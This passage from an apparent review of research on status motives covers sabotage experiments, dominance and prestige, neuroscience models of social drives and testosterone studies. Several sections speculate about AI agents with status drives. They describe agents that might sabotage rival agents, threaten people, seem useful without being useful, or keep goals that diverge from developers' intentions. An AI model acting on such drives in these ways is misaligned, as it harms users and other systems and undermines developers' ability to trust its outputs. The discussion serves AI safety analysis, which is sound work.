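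Members of some groups received no information about each other's results. In other groups, the screen showed all three scores after each round, and new partners could see how often each person had come first and last. A further set of groups saw the ranking and could then pay five cents a point to change it. Members of some of these groups could buy points for themselves, while members of the rest could take points away from each other. Victims could see that they had lost points but not who was responsible.

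| Group | Average score from work | Average final score | No work at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 23.15 | 23.15 | 7.77% |
| Ranking only | 28.84 | 28.84 | 0.60% |
| Ranking, can buy points | 28.14 | 28.99 | 6.17% |
| Ranking, can sabotage | 25.51 | 25.09 | 8.19% |

The ranking alone raised output by about a quarter, and people who ranked low in one round worked harder in the next. Other studies that Charness and colleagues cite also found that people on fixed pay worked harder when they could compare themselves with others. But in a field experiment by Barankay, salespeople who learned their rank put in less effort, apparently because their rank disappointed them.

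Letting participants sabotage each other undid about two thirds of this gain. The sabotage itself took less than half a point per round from the average participant, and the other 3.3 points of the loss came from people doing less work. Participants who never sabotaged anyone worked less even in rounds when nobody sabotaged them, which Charness and colleagues attribute to the discouraging effect of a hostile workplace.

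In a given round, about 7% of participants paid for sabotage and 15% bought points for themselves. Over the whole session, 35% did each at least once. Those who sabotaged in a round spent an average of 20% of that round's wage on it, though it could not earn them anything.

Saboteurs mostly targeted people ranked immediately above them or people with the same score. The formal models predict this for an agent that cares about rank, and it differs from the money-burning results, where the richest lost most. It is also evidence against plain nastiness as the motive, because a nasty person would have no reason to spare the one in last place. Some of the sabotage was revenge, however. People who had lost points in one round sabotaged more in the next, even though they had new partners.

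People who paid to change the ranking worked harder in the next round than those who didn't, so sabotage did not replace effort. An employer who judged people only by effort might therefore rate some of the saboteurs highly.

The experiment is an imperfect test for a status drive because future partners could see each person's record of first and last places, so participants may have been paying to impress strangers or avoid embarrassment. Charness and colleagues included the record deliberately because they thought status requires publicity. The results show that some people will pay for a rank others can see, but not whether they would pay for one only they knew about.

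### When concern for rank turns into harm

Making the ranking more vivid increased sabotage. In some groups, the person in first place received a picture of a gold medal and the person in last place a donkey hat. The symbols added no information, but the share of people who sabotaged someone in a given round rose from 7% to 14%, and the share who did so at least once rose from 35% to 51%. Average effort fell slightly. Every group that could sabotage also saw a ranking, so the experiment doesn't show how much sabotage would have occurred without one.

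Even when participants saw only approximate scores for their partners, 50% still sabotaged at least once. Participants from the same school sabotaged each other less and bought more points for themselves, as though they still wanted to win but preferred not to do it at a schoolmate's expense.

In some experiments, people destroy a partner's money at a much higher rate when the partner cannot be sure whom to blame. Destroying money was free in Abbink and Sadrieh's original joy-of-destruction game. In the version where victims always knew if their partner had done it, the destruction rate was 8.5% and fell over time. In the version where chance sometimes destroyed the money as well, the rate was nearly 40%. When Abbink and Herrmann repeated the comparison with a single round and a price of one unit for every five destroyed, the rates were 10% and 25.8%.

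Karakostas and colleagues found a weaker effect across all the studies. People destroyed less often when other participants could see what they did, but the estimate was only marginally significant, and being seen only by the victim made no clear difference. Jeon and Mago describe experiments by Bauer and colleagues with over 10,000 people, in which destructive choices rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided in groups and nobody could trace the decision to an individual.

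The price of doing harm seems to matter less than the formula suggests. Karakostas and colleagues found no effect of price across their full set of studies, though in the subset of money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, people destroyed less often when they had to pay for it. Sabotage was cheap in the ranking experiment, but Charness and colleagues always charged the same price, so they couldn't measure how much sabotage a higher price would have prevented.

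Charness and colleagues also kept the groups at three people, so there is only indirect evidence that having more rivals discourages sabotage. A point that people bought for themselves improved their position against both rivals, whereas a point of sabotage affected only one. As the researchers had predicted, people in the groups without medals bought about twice as many points for themselves as points of sabotage. With more rivals, the advantage of raising one's own score would be greater. But medals seem to have weakened this preference, since people who could win them bought at least as much sabotage as people in the groups without medals bought points for themselves.

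Fear can lead people to harm each other even when neither wishes to outrank the other. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Abbink and de Haan in which two players worked side by side for several rounds. A player could pay to "deactivate" the other, which wiped out the other's earnings and prevented retaliation. Nobody did this when only one player had the option. When both had it, the deactivation rate was 77.8%, and most of the strikes came in the first round. Simunovic and colleagues found a similar pattern in a one-round game, and most people who had struck first chose to defend themselves instead once they could.

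Similarly, two AI agents might sabotage each other because each suspected the other of having a status drive, even if neither had one. Backing up their work might do more to prevent this than any change to their motives.

### Applying the results to artificial agents

The stakes in these experiments were small. A round of decoding earned one euro, and taking four points from a rival cost twenty cents. Charness and colleagues expect more sabotage at higher stakes, given that people sabotage for so little. They may be right if the rank is worth more, but if only the price of sabotage rises, people could do less of it. The experiments don't show that a student who pays twenty cents to avoid a donkey hat would pay a month's salary to avoid it.

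Guilt, sympathy and fear of punishment also affect how people behave in experiments. When 65% of participants in a ranking experiment never sabotage anyone, they may not care about rank, or they may care but feel bad about cheating. The difference between the hidden and open versions of the joy-of-destruction game suggests that restraint is a large part of the reason. In an experiment by Blackwell and Diamond, 22% of the participants destroyed money, but nobody did after hugging beforehand. An engineered agent might have a status drive and none of these restraints. It could then behave much worse than people who want to be ahead just as strongly, and the experiments would underestimate the danger.

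But people have reasons besides rank to do harm, and an engineered agent may lack them. Zizzo and Oswald's poorer players resented those who had been given an advantage based on alphabetical order, and some of Charness and colleagues' participants wanted revenge on someone they could no longer find. Boredom probably matters too, since players in one joy-of-destruction experiment destroyed less when they had something else to do. An agent that cared only about its rank would not want to punish undeserved wealth, so rates of money-burning among people may overestimate how often it would do harm for its own sake.

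The percentages are therefore hard to turn into a forecast. They also come from groups in which some people sabotaged and others never did, whereas many instances of one model might all behave alike.

The effect of being watched may carry over least well to AI agents. People behave better in front of others partly because they care what those others think of them, even strangers they won't meet again. An agent that wants admiration would have a similar reason to avoid getting caught, but one that wants only a high rank, like the fifth assistant, would not unless getting caught lowered its rank.

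## Studies of dominance and prestige in human groups

In the ranking experiments, students could rise in rank only by scoring points or by taking points away from others. In ordinary groups, people also gain standing because others admire or fear them. Psychologists have studied whether admiration and fear both raise a person's standing, how long each lasts, and how people who seek one or the other treat the rest of the group.

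### Deference as a price

Henrich and Gil-White offer an evolutionary explanation for the exchange of deference for access. Copying a good hunter is easier than discovering everything by trial and error, so evolution favoured people who could spot the most successful members of their group and learn from them. But many people want a good hunter's limited time. *The evolution of prestige* proposes that people therefore evolved a tendency to flatter and court the person they want to learn from.

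The hunter gains influence as well as flattery. According to Cheng and colleagues, followers adopt some of his opinions because they copy him, and to stay in his favour they go along with his wishes even when they disagree.

Dominance is much older than prestige and doesn't require any skill worth copying. Maner and Case (2016) illustrate it with chimpanzees in *Dominance and Prestige*. An alpha male raises his hair to look bigger and charges at rivals. Fights are fairly rare because everyone could get badly hurt, but the threat of one keeps subordinates in line. Among humans, the threat is more often to withhold something, such as a job.

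A hunter who wants admiration has a reason to be useful, because learners can defer to someone else if he stops sharing what he knows. A bully's victims obey him to avoid harm, so he gains nothing by being useful to them and may gain by making them weaker.

The hunter has an incentive to help only when his pupils will notice. If he taught them everything, they would have no further reason to seek his favor, so he might do best to teach generously but keep a few tricks to himself.

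An AI would not inherit the evolved tendency to seek the favor of good teachers, though it might learn something similar from human text. But any agent, evolved or not, would have an incentive to be useful if it wanted admiration and dealt with people who could withdraw it.

### Influence among strangers

Researchers had disagreed about how people rise in a group. Some argued that people rise only by seeming competent and generous, and others that threats and aggression are at least part of the explanation. Cheng and colleagues (2013) tested whether both routes could work in the same groups.

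In one study, 191 students worked in 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student first privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and a good one would earn each member $5. Afterwards, members rated one another on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her" for dominance and "I respect and admire him/her" for prestige.

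The researchers measured influence by asking the group members, asking two assistants who watched the videos, and checking how close the group's final ranking came to each student's private one. The table shows each measure's correlation with dominance and prestige, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as group members rated it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
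| Influence, as outside observers rated it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much group members liked the student | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige both correlated with influence on every measure, but only prestige correlated with being liked. Dominance and prestige were unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), and students who scored high on both had no more influence than the sum of the two effects would predict.

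Dominance and prestige together accounted for 84% of the variation in how influential students seemed to their groups, but for only 12% of the variation in their actual influence, measured by how closely the group's ranking matched the student's private one. Cheng and colleagues suggest the second figure is lower because people resist overturning decisions they have already made. The measure of actual influence is also imperfect, because a student whose private ranking happened to resemble everyone else's would look influential without having persuaded anybody.

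The participants were not very frightened of one another. The average score was 2.34 for dominance and 4.93 for prestige on a scale from 1 to 7. Strangers solving a puzzle for $5 have little to threaten one another with, so the dominance scores may mostly reflect pushiness. The study therefore shows that forceful people can get their way in a short meeting, but not that they can do so by frightening others.

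### Whether the power to harm raises status

Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) doubt that the power to harm does much to raise status. They compared ratings of many personal characteristics across 14 countries and found that characteristics that help someone benefit others predicted status. The power to harm added little to the prediction once they controlled for those characteristics.

Ratings like these record what people believe about status, and Cheng and colleagues warn that such beliefs can be wrong. For example, married couples rate an accommodating way of talking as a good means of influence, although it goes with having less say in decisions. Cheng and colleagues also respond to earlier experiments in which bossy participants gained no influence. They argue that these participants were actors who posed no real threat, since the others either resisted them or saw them only on video.

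Part of the disagreement is about whether status means only respect or also influence. Someone who frightens a committee into adopting his plan has influence over it, even if every member despises him. A status seeker that cares only about getting its way may be satisfied with influence of this kind.

Whether threats work also seems to depend on the group. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of children aged three to six in which taking toys and insulting others gave children control of a toy about as often as helping and making suggestions did. In other studies, physical fitness and threats were among the best predictors of influence at ages 9 to 13 but were unrelated to it at ages 14 to 17.

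Another difficulty is that one person can be both admired and feared. Cheng and colleagues treat dominance and prestige as strategies anyone can use, rather than types of people. Zeng and colleagues point out that formal authority tends to bring dominance, and that traits that make someone dominant can also benefit others. A strong fighter, for example, might both frighten and protect his neighbours. If people rate strength as good for status, we can't tell from the ratings alone how much of his standing comes from gratitude and how much from fear.

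Researchers still use the distinction between dominance and prestige. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From reading to following*, credit it with insights into how informal leaders emerge in work groups, among other things. They report that people see dominant individuals as assertive but not especially warm, and prestigious individuals as both assertive and warm.

### How long each kind of standing lasts

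The moon task lasted 20 minutes, which may have favoured forceful people, because strangers can tell at once who is pushy but need time to find out who does good work.

Redhead, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, followed student project groups of three to five people through a 16-week semester and had teammates rate one another. Dominance and prestige both raised a student's rank at first, but only prestige raised it over time. Rank also increased later prestige, so a student who got ahead early, perhaps by luck, would find it easier to stay admired.

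Redhead and colleagues had expected dominance to fade in these groups, which had no formal leaders and whose members worked towards a shared result. They expect it to last longer where aggression is normal, during wars, and in organisations where people's official positions let them reward and punish others. The result is therefore reassuring about teams of equals, but it is little evidence about groups led by a boss who can fire people.

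Even for groups without such power, the question isn't settled. *Two ways to stay at the top* (MacClanahan, Maner and Cheng, in press as of 2021) calls dominance and prestige viable strategies for both gaining and maintaining rank.

### Wanting respect and wanting authority

These studies show what gives people standing, but not what they want. In a 2015 review, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland address this question more directly and conclude that the desire for status is a fundamental motive. They argue that people's health and happiness depend partly on their status, and that people across cultures, ages and personalities put a lot of effort into managing it. They also argue that the desire for status is not just a need to belong.

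Anderson and colleagues define status as respect and voluntary deference, so their conclusion that people have a fundamental desire for status applies to prestige. It doesn't show that people have a fundamental desire to be feared. The evidence also can't fully separate wanting respect for its own sake from wanting the benefits it brings.

A desire for respect doesn't guarantee peaceful behaviour. In a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite, 48% of men and 45% of women said concern for their status or reputation was the main reason for their last act of aggression.

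People who want admiration also tend to want authority. Maner and Case used questionnaires to measure prestige motivation by agreement with statements like "I like to be admired for my achievements", and dominance motivation by agreement with statements like "I like to give orders and get things going". Across their studies, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.65. A designer who wanted to copy people's wish for admiration but not their wish for authority would have to separate two motives that often go together.

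### Leaders who protect their power

In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) ran five experiments on whether leaders use their power for the group or for themselves. Most leaders acted in the group's interest, but those with high dominance motivation who could lose their position used their power for themselves.

In the set-up Maner and Case describe, participants in the leader role could direct the group's work, evaluate the other members and decide how much to pay them. The experimenter told some leaders that the roles might change depending on how everyone performed, and told others that their position was safe. In a third condition, everyone had equal authority. The experimenter then mentioned in passing that one member was especially good at the task.

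In one experiment, leaders assigned roles for building a puzzle as a group. Insecure leaders with high dominance motivation tended to make the skilled member the timer, who only held a stopwatch, and have others direct and build. In another experiment, too many people had supposedly turned up, and the leader could say who should leave. These leaders tended to send away the skilled member and keep one whom the experimenter had described as fairly inept. In a further experiment, they had clues that would help the group and kept most of the best ones to themselves.

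Later experiments found subtler tactics. In *On keeping your enemies close* (Mead and Maner, 2012), participants arranged two seats, one for themselves and one for a skilled group member. Insecure leaders with high dominance motivation sat about 5 inches from their subordinate, while equally dominance-motivated people in groups of equals sat about 25 inches from their peer. The more they worried about the other person outperforming them, the closer they sat.

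Maner and Case also describe leaders who put a talented subordinate alone in a room, though they knew the group would do better together, or gave a difficult maths task to a student of literature and creative writing. These tactics resemble the sabotage in the ranking experiments but are harder to detect, because the leaders took no points from anyone and each decision could pass for bad management.

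Leaders with high prestige motivation gave skilled members influential roles, shared their clues and encouraged the best performers to get to know the others, even when their own position was at risk.

Leaders with high dominance motivation also treated skilled members well when their own position was safe, so someone who watched them only then would have had no reason to worry. They also behaved better when their group was competing with another group, and came to see skilled members as allies. This change helps the group, but it may only shift the leaders' rivalry from their own members to the other group.

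People who have no power yet can also do damage. In experiments that Maner and Case describe, the role of leader was still open to every participant. Those with high dominance motivation spread negative gossip, disrupted communication between others and preferred an unstable hierarchy, even though the experimenters had told them that a stable one would be better for the group.

The wish for admiration may be less safe than these results suggest. The researchers estimated the effect of each motive while holding the other constant, but many people with high prestige motivation also have high dominance motivation and may behave accordingly.

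The prestige questionnaire also doesn't distinguish wanting admiration from wanting more of it than others get. The experiments therefore show that people who want admiration treat skilled colleagues well, but they don't show whether people who want to be the most admired do the same.

### Where prestige turns competitive

Someone who wants admiration competes with others for attention, which is limited. In a second study by Cheng and colleagues, 59 students wore eye trackers while watching short clips of three people from one of the moon-task groups. The students looked more at people they rated as dominant or prestigious, even after the researchers controlled for how much each person talked and where they sat. Each extra point on either scale was associated with about two more seconds of looking over two minutes of video.

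Two seconds is not much, but a viewer who spends them looking at one person can't spend them looking at the others on the screen. The learner's time is limited in the same way in Henrich and Gil-White's theory. Someone with one free afternoon a week can respect two teachers but study with only one of them.

Status seekers can also fake skill. Judging skill directly is hard, so people rely on shortcuts. Redhead and colleagues note that learners watch whom others defer to, and sometimes assume that someone who is successful in one field knows about another. Someone with a few admirers may then attract more without becoming more skilled. Maner and Case add that in short meetings people may mistake dominance for expertise. The hunter's incentive is therefore to seem useful, which doesn't require being useful when usefulness is hard to check, as with the ranked assistants.

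Even a skilled leader may make decisions that please the group but harm it. Maner and Case describe experiments in which leaders with high prestige motivation dropped their first choice and went along with the group's opinion when subordinates could see the decision, but kept their choice when the decision was private. Such leaders may avoid unpopular decisions, and Maner and Case suspect they would also struggle to give negative feedback.

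Fear of losing standing can also make people overly cautious. In another experiment, participants could bet some of the $5 they had earned on their performance in a task, tripling the bet if they did well and losing it if they didn't. When the experimenters made them leaders, participants with low dominance and prestige motivation bet more, while those who scored high on these motives bet less.

It is less clear how often people who want admiration attack their rivals. Under the theory, they have a reason to, because a teacher who persuades pupils that a rival is a fraud gains pupils without teaching any better. But in the experiments where the group had no leader yet, participants with high prestige motivation did not use antisocial tactics such as gossip, and if anything tried to help the group work smoothly.

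They may have had little to gain by attacking anyone, though. Members of a group with a shared task benefit from one another's talent, and a member who spreads rumours risks losing the respect of the people she wants to impress. The experiments don't cover situations like that of two teachers who compete for the same pupils. The teachers don't share a task, and either of them can spread a rumour without the pupils finding out where it came from.

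### Outdoing one another in giving

Competition for admiration can also lead people to give more. Cheng's *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* describes the "Big Man" leaders of many small-scale societies, who can't force anyone to do anything. Their influence depends on attracting followers by using their skills to benefit others. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which people who contributed a lot to a shared fund gained influence in their group.

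Redhead and colleagues describe this as an exchange in which people give something up by sharing food or knowledge, but gain more from the high rank they get in return. When several people want the same rank, each has a reason to give more than the others. Researchers call this competitive generosity or competitive altruism.

Suppose two merchants each want to be known as the most generous person in their village. One has given 4 points towards a well and the other 3. If the second gives 2 more, he takes the lead and the village gets a better well. His rival may then give more too, and the village benefits each time.

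The same contest can also reward behaviour that doesn't help anyone. The second merchant might spend half a point spreading a rumour that the first one's money was stolen. If people believed it, he would take the lead with fewer points than he would have had to give, and the village would gain nothing. He might also give an impressive statue instead of something useful. At some potlatches, ceremonial feasts among Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast, hosts gained standing by giving away large amounts of property, and sometimes by destroying it.

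The form the contest takes depends largely on the audience. If the villagers can see who paid for what, and care more about water than statues, the merchants do best by paying for wells. Spreading rumours is risky if the villagers are likely to trace them. Redhead and colleagues also note that prestigious people who behave arrogantly may lose their standing, which gives the winner a reason to stay modest.

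The villagers also need at least two merchants, because a merchant who wants only to be ahead has no reason to pay for a second well once his rival has left town.

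## Brain-based accounts of where status motives come from

A designer who wants an AI to care about being admired, but not about being feared, has to know how the brain produces these motives and whether one can occur without the other. The studies of leaders can't answer these questions, because they infer motives from questionnaires and behaviour. Byrnes has proposed a detailed mechanism, but it is mostly untested. Neuroscientists have run many experiments on rank, though few measure what makes people want it.

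### A reward for other people's feelings

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The first, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, starts out with almost no knowledge and learns over a lifetime. The second, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, consists of circuits specified by genes, and its signals make up the human reward function.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes asks how the second part could reward anything social. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute. This feels good, but your genes can't contain a rule about Xiu. Your brain stores the news as a pattern of activity in the cortex that would be different in someone else's brain, so the innate circuits have no built-in way to interpret it.

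Byrnes's account starts with detectors simple enough for genes to build. He thinks the brainstem has some that respond to faces, voices and eye contact, like the one it has for skittering spiders. When one fires, it switches on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about another person". Learning then extends the signal to cases where nobody is in sight, just as people get nervous when they hear there is a spider behind them.

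The signal also turns attention away from your own body for a fraction of a second. The part of the cortex that represents feelings normally tracks your own, but when that link breaks, it settles on whatever feeling fits the person you are looking at. If Zoe looks stressed, the idea of stress becomes active. Your brain has learned from your own experience to connect that idea with real stress, so the innate circuits receive input they can use. They still can't identify Zoe, but they can detect that somebody else seems to feel bad.

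The circuit then turns the other person's apparent pleasure or displeasure into a reward. Two further quantities affect the result. One is a "friend or enemy" setting, which is positive for people you feel are on your side and negative for people you hate. The other is how important the encounter feels, which Byrnes ties to the jolt of arousal you get on noticing the person. In simplified form:

reward = friend-or-enemy setting × importance × how pleased the other person seems

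Suppose the setting is +1 for friends and −1 for enemies, and importance is 2 for your boss and 1 for your neighbour. If a boss you like seems pleased by 3 points, you get a reward of 6 (1 × 2 × 3). If a neighbour you like seems equally pleased, you get 3. If you hate the neighbour, you get −3 when he seems pleased by 3 points and +3 when he seems equally displeased. Byrnes calls this the "compassion / spite circuit" because flipping the sign of the setting turns compassion into spite.

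The comparison formula uses the same β for every rival. In the circuit, the weight differs from person to person and can change sign, so a friend's pleasure counts as a gain and an enemy's as a loss. The circuit also responds to how other people seem to feel, regardless of what they have.

### Four rewards from one circuit

So far, the circuit explains why you might want your friends to be happy, but not why you would want them to admire you. Byrnes thinks the wish to be admired comes from when the circuit fires. Eye contact is one of its strongest triggers, and someone who is looking you in the eye is usually thinking about you, as is someone who walks up and says hello. The circuit therefore tends to fire when the other person's feelings are about you, and you learn to want people to feel good when they think of you.

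In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's output into four rewards, depending on whether you see the other person as a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want friends to be happy | Approval Reward: you want friends to like you, be impressed and give you credit |
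| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with enemies |

Byrnes traces the pursuit of prestige mainly to Approval Reward. In his experience, people with strong Approval Reward often don't have strong Sympathy Reward, or the reverse, even though one circuit produces both. He explains this by differences in what sets off the circuit in each person's life. He imagines a woman called Phoebe who hardly reacts when she hears someone talking in the distance, but reacts strongly when someone addresses her. Her circuit fires mostly when people are thinking about her, so she grows up wanting admiration more than she wants other people to be well.

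The same could happen to an AI with an exact copy of the circuit. An assistant that encounters people only when they give it instructions or rate its answers would be in Phoebe's position. The designer would have to get the AI's experiences right as well as its reward function.

Byrnes used to think people wanted admiration from those they admired themselves. He now thinks they want it from anyone with whom an encounter feels important, including a boss they only mildly like. His nine-year-old craves his parents' admiration, but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him.

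Approval Reward alone doesn't make people care about being ahead, but rivalry could still arise through the friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes suggests that this setting shifts towards "friend" when thinking of a person feels good, and perhaps towards "enemy" when it feels bad. Suppose two apprentices both want their master's praise, and one keeps hearing the other praised. If he feels disappointed often enough when he thinks of his colleague, he may start to see him as an enemy, and Schadenfreude Reward would then make the colleague's mistakes pleasant to watch. He would behave as if he had a positive β towards his colleague, though at first he wanted only to be liked.

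### The drive to feel feared

Byrnes attributes the pursuit of dominance mainly to a separate circuit, which he calls the "drive to feel feared". It works in much the same way, but it rewards you for the other person's fear or submission instead of their pleasure. Byrnes thinks evolution would favour such a drive because an animal that enjoys seeing others submit will tend to get first pick of food and mates without having to fight for them.

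Byrnes points out that the circuit could wrongly fire when your friend cowers before a bully who is threatening you too. He suggests that the circuit switches off when you are afraid yourself.

If the two circuits are separate, a designer could build one without the other. Maner and Case found a correlation between wanting admiration and wanting authority, but separate circuits could also produce it. In Byrnes's model, arousal strengthens both circuits, so people who react strongly to others might have more of both motives even though neither depends on the other. An AI without the drive to feel feared could still threaten people if threats got it something else it wanted.

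### The missing neurons

Nobody has identified the groups of neurons that this hypothesis requires. Byrnes says he doesn't know where the ones behind the friend-or-enemy setting are, but he guesses that they are somewhere in the middle of the hypothalamus and form two groups that suppress each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. He also says that his confidence falls as the argument goes on, and that the specific social drives belong to its newest and most speculative part. A May 2026 version is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

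The hypothesis is testable in principle. Researchers could find the neurons that detect faces, see which cells they connect to, and study those cells one by one. Byrnes also hopes for a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks is years rather than decades away.

There is some indirect evidence from animals. In a 2014 study that Byrnes cites, rats released other rats from a restraint only if they felt friendly towards them, which fits the friend-or-enemy setting. But Byrnes acknowledges that the helpers might simply find other rats' happy squeaks rewarding, and he knows of no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate. The compassionate half of the circuit is therefore somewhat better supported than the spiteful half.

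### Rank in the brain scanner

Researchers have studied how the human brain responds to rank using functional MRI, which infers brain activity from changes in blood flow. In *Know Your Place* (2008), Zink, Tong and colleagues had 72 volunteers play a computer game and assigned each a rank, supposedly based on skill. The screen showed other players as superior or inferior. According to MindBlog's *Personality dominance* (2008), the other players were really computers, and the researchers had rigged both the games and the ranks.

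Seeing a superior player activated brain systems for attention and for judging what matters, especially a region at the side of the prefrontal cortex, whether the ranking was fixed or could change. *Human brain appears hard wired for hierarchy*, an account by NIMH, where Zink worked, reports that when rank was at stake, results that could make a player superior increased activity in circuits that control the intention to act. Results that could signal a fall in rank activated circuits that process emotional pain and frustration.

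Zink and colleagues show that even an invented rank affects the brain, which supports the idea that people care about rank. The result doesn't show that this concern is hard-wired, because adults have spent decades in schools and jobs where rank has consequences, and their brains could have learned to respond this way. Regions that process frustration also respond to setbacks that don't involve other people, so activity there isn't necessarily a response to status.

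Later studies have looked at how people learn who ranks where. Kumaran, Melo and Duzel (2012), in *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies*, taught participants a ranking of people and a ranking of things, then had them use both to make investments. Amygdala activity tracked how participants learned the ranking of people, but not the ranking of things, so the brain does seem to treat social rank as special in some way. In *Social brains and divides* (Ligneul et al., 2017), participants competed against three opponents at quickly judging which way arrows pointed, winning about 33%, 50% or 66% of the time depending on the opponent. When they later saw the opponents' faces without playing, activity in two regions reflected the ranks they had learned from winning and losing.

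A more recent experiment, reported in *Distinctive Roles of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Subregions in Strategic Conformity* (2023), comes closer to testing approval. In it, 45 participants saw whether a partner of higher or lower rank shared their preferences. Two regions that respond to many kinds of reward, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, were more active when a higher-ranked partner agreed than when a lower-ranked one did. Chance alone would produce differences this large about once in 200 experiments. The result fits Byrnes's view that approval counts for more when it comes from someone important, but it also fits the simpler explanation that agreement from a higher-ranked partner is better evidence of being right.

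*Neural mechanisms of social dominance* (2015), a review, reports that results like these depend a good deal on the task, but that six regions appear consistently when people perceive or learn about dominance. They include the amygdala, the striatum and parts of the prefrontal cortex, which in Byrnes's scheme belong to the part of the brain that learns. The scans are therefore better evidence of how people represent rank than of any innate reward for it.

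*The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* (2022) describes studies in which a monkey's rank was correlated with the volume of grey matter in its hypothalamus, brainstem and amygdala. But causation could run either way, since years at the top or bottom of a group may change the brain. The hypothalamus also regulates hunger, temperature and stress, which may differ between high- and low-ranking monkeys, so its correlation with rank may not reflect a status motive.

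### Changing the rank of a mouse

Mice allow a more direct test, because researchers can alter a mouse's brain and see whether its rank changes. They usually measure rank with the tube test, in which two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and the one that backs out loses. Wang and colleagues reported in 2011 that higher-ranking mice received stronger input to certain neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex. Strengthening the connections to these neurons raised a mouse's rank in its cage, and weakening them lowered it.

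In 2017, Zhou and colleagues controlled neurons in this region during the contests. Activating the neurons made mice win at once, and silencing them made mice lose. Repeated wins also caused a lasting change in the input the region receives from the thalamus, another part of the brain, and mice that had risen in rank in the tube test later did better in a different kind of contest.

Unlike scans of human volunteers, these experiments show that prefrontal activity can cause a change in rank, but they don't show that the mice wanted a higher rank. The neurons fired when a mouse pushed or resisted, so stimulating them may have made the mouse more persistent at whatever it was doing, and a mouse that refuses to back out of a tube will win whether or not it cares about rank.

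The tube test also measures only dominance, and mice do not gain status from pupils who admire their skill. The review of rodents and primates notes that their social behaviour differs considerably. The most relevant lesson for AI may be that an agent can gain rank through a general ability such as persistence. If developers made a system more persistent, it could win more contests with other systems even if its motivation to win stayed the same.

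### Generous and hostile effects of testosterone

Some researchers think that testosterone makes men do whatever raises their status, rather than simply making them aggressive. That might mean hitting back in one situation and being generous in another. In *Testosterone causes both prosocial and antisocial status-enhancing behaviors in human males* (2016), Dreher, Dunne and colleagues tested this idea in a double-blind experiment, injecting 40 young men with either testosterone or a placebo.

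The men then played a version of the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In this version, the second player could also pay to punish or reward the first. Men who had received testosterone punished unfair proposers more but also rewarded generous ones more. Dreher and colleagues interpret the generosity as a "status display", according to Medical Xpress' *Testosterone found to increase both social and antisocial behavior in men* (2016).

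The results don't require this interpretation, because a man who repays kindness with kindness and insults with insults would behave the same way even if he had no interest in status. The experiment does rule out the idea that testosterone only makes men hostile.

Other experiments have had mixed results. The finding in Nave, Nadler and colleagues' *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (2018) fits the status theory well. In *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males* (2018), Wagels, Votinov and colleagues gave 103 men either testosterone or a placebo, and those on testosterone reacted more strongly to provocation. But in *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (2009), the hormone made men less generous.

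Kutlikova, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Testosterone eliminates strategic prosocial behavior through impacting choice consistency in healthy males*, found that testosterone removed the extra helpfulness men show when others are watching. If the hormone strengthened the wish to be admired, it should have increased that helpfulness. It may mainly strengthen the pursuit of dominance, and ignoring an audience can itself look dominant. But a theory that can explain both more generosity and less is hard to refute.

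The link between testosterone and dominance also seems to depend on a man's status. In *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players’ status increases*, Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023) returned to a real social group they had studied before and linked testosterone to dominant play among men whose status had since risen. In monkeys, status also affects testosterone, which rises when a male becomes the alpha.

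Natural differences in testosterone between men predict very little about their social behavior. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* (2024) reports that testosterone levels in hair were unrelated to social decisions in a large group of young adults. Earlier research that it cites found correlations of 0.08 and 0.06 between natural testosterone and aggression or dominance, so testosterone explained less than 1% of the variation.

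Although an AI has no hormones, its reward function could include a number that sets how much it cares about status. If Dreher and colleagues are right, raising that number might make the AI more helpful when people treat it well and more vengeful when they don't. A developer who tested only friendly interactions would think the change was an improvement.

### Whether evolution installed a wish for status

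AI safety researchers often cite evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a desire for sex rather than for descendants as such. Once people invented condoms, they could satisfy that desire without having children. An AI's training might similarly give it goals that match its developers' intentions only until circumstances change.

In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre argues that natural selection somehow made status itself a human goal, and that this goal has survived the move to modern life remarkably well. The sources of status vary greatly between cultures and keep changing, yet people everywhere learn to recognise status. They also plan for it, sometimes decades ahead, in careers that had no equivalent when humans evolved.

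Some readers objected that natural selection had no aim of making people want status, so it can't be said to have succeeded. Tyre agreed that his essay was badly written and later defended a narrower claim. He had heard people argue that evolution could make humans want only things close to what they can sense, such as a sweet taste, and status seems to be a counterexample. One could list many of the physical features that heterosexual men find attractive, and these stay attractive even if a man learns that a woman is infertile. Tyre can't write a similar list for status, since people seek prestige even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces.

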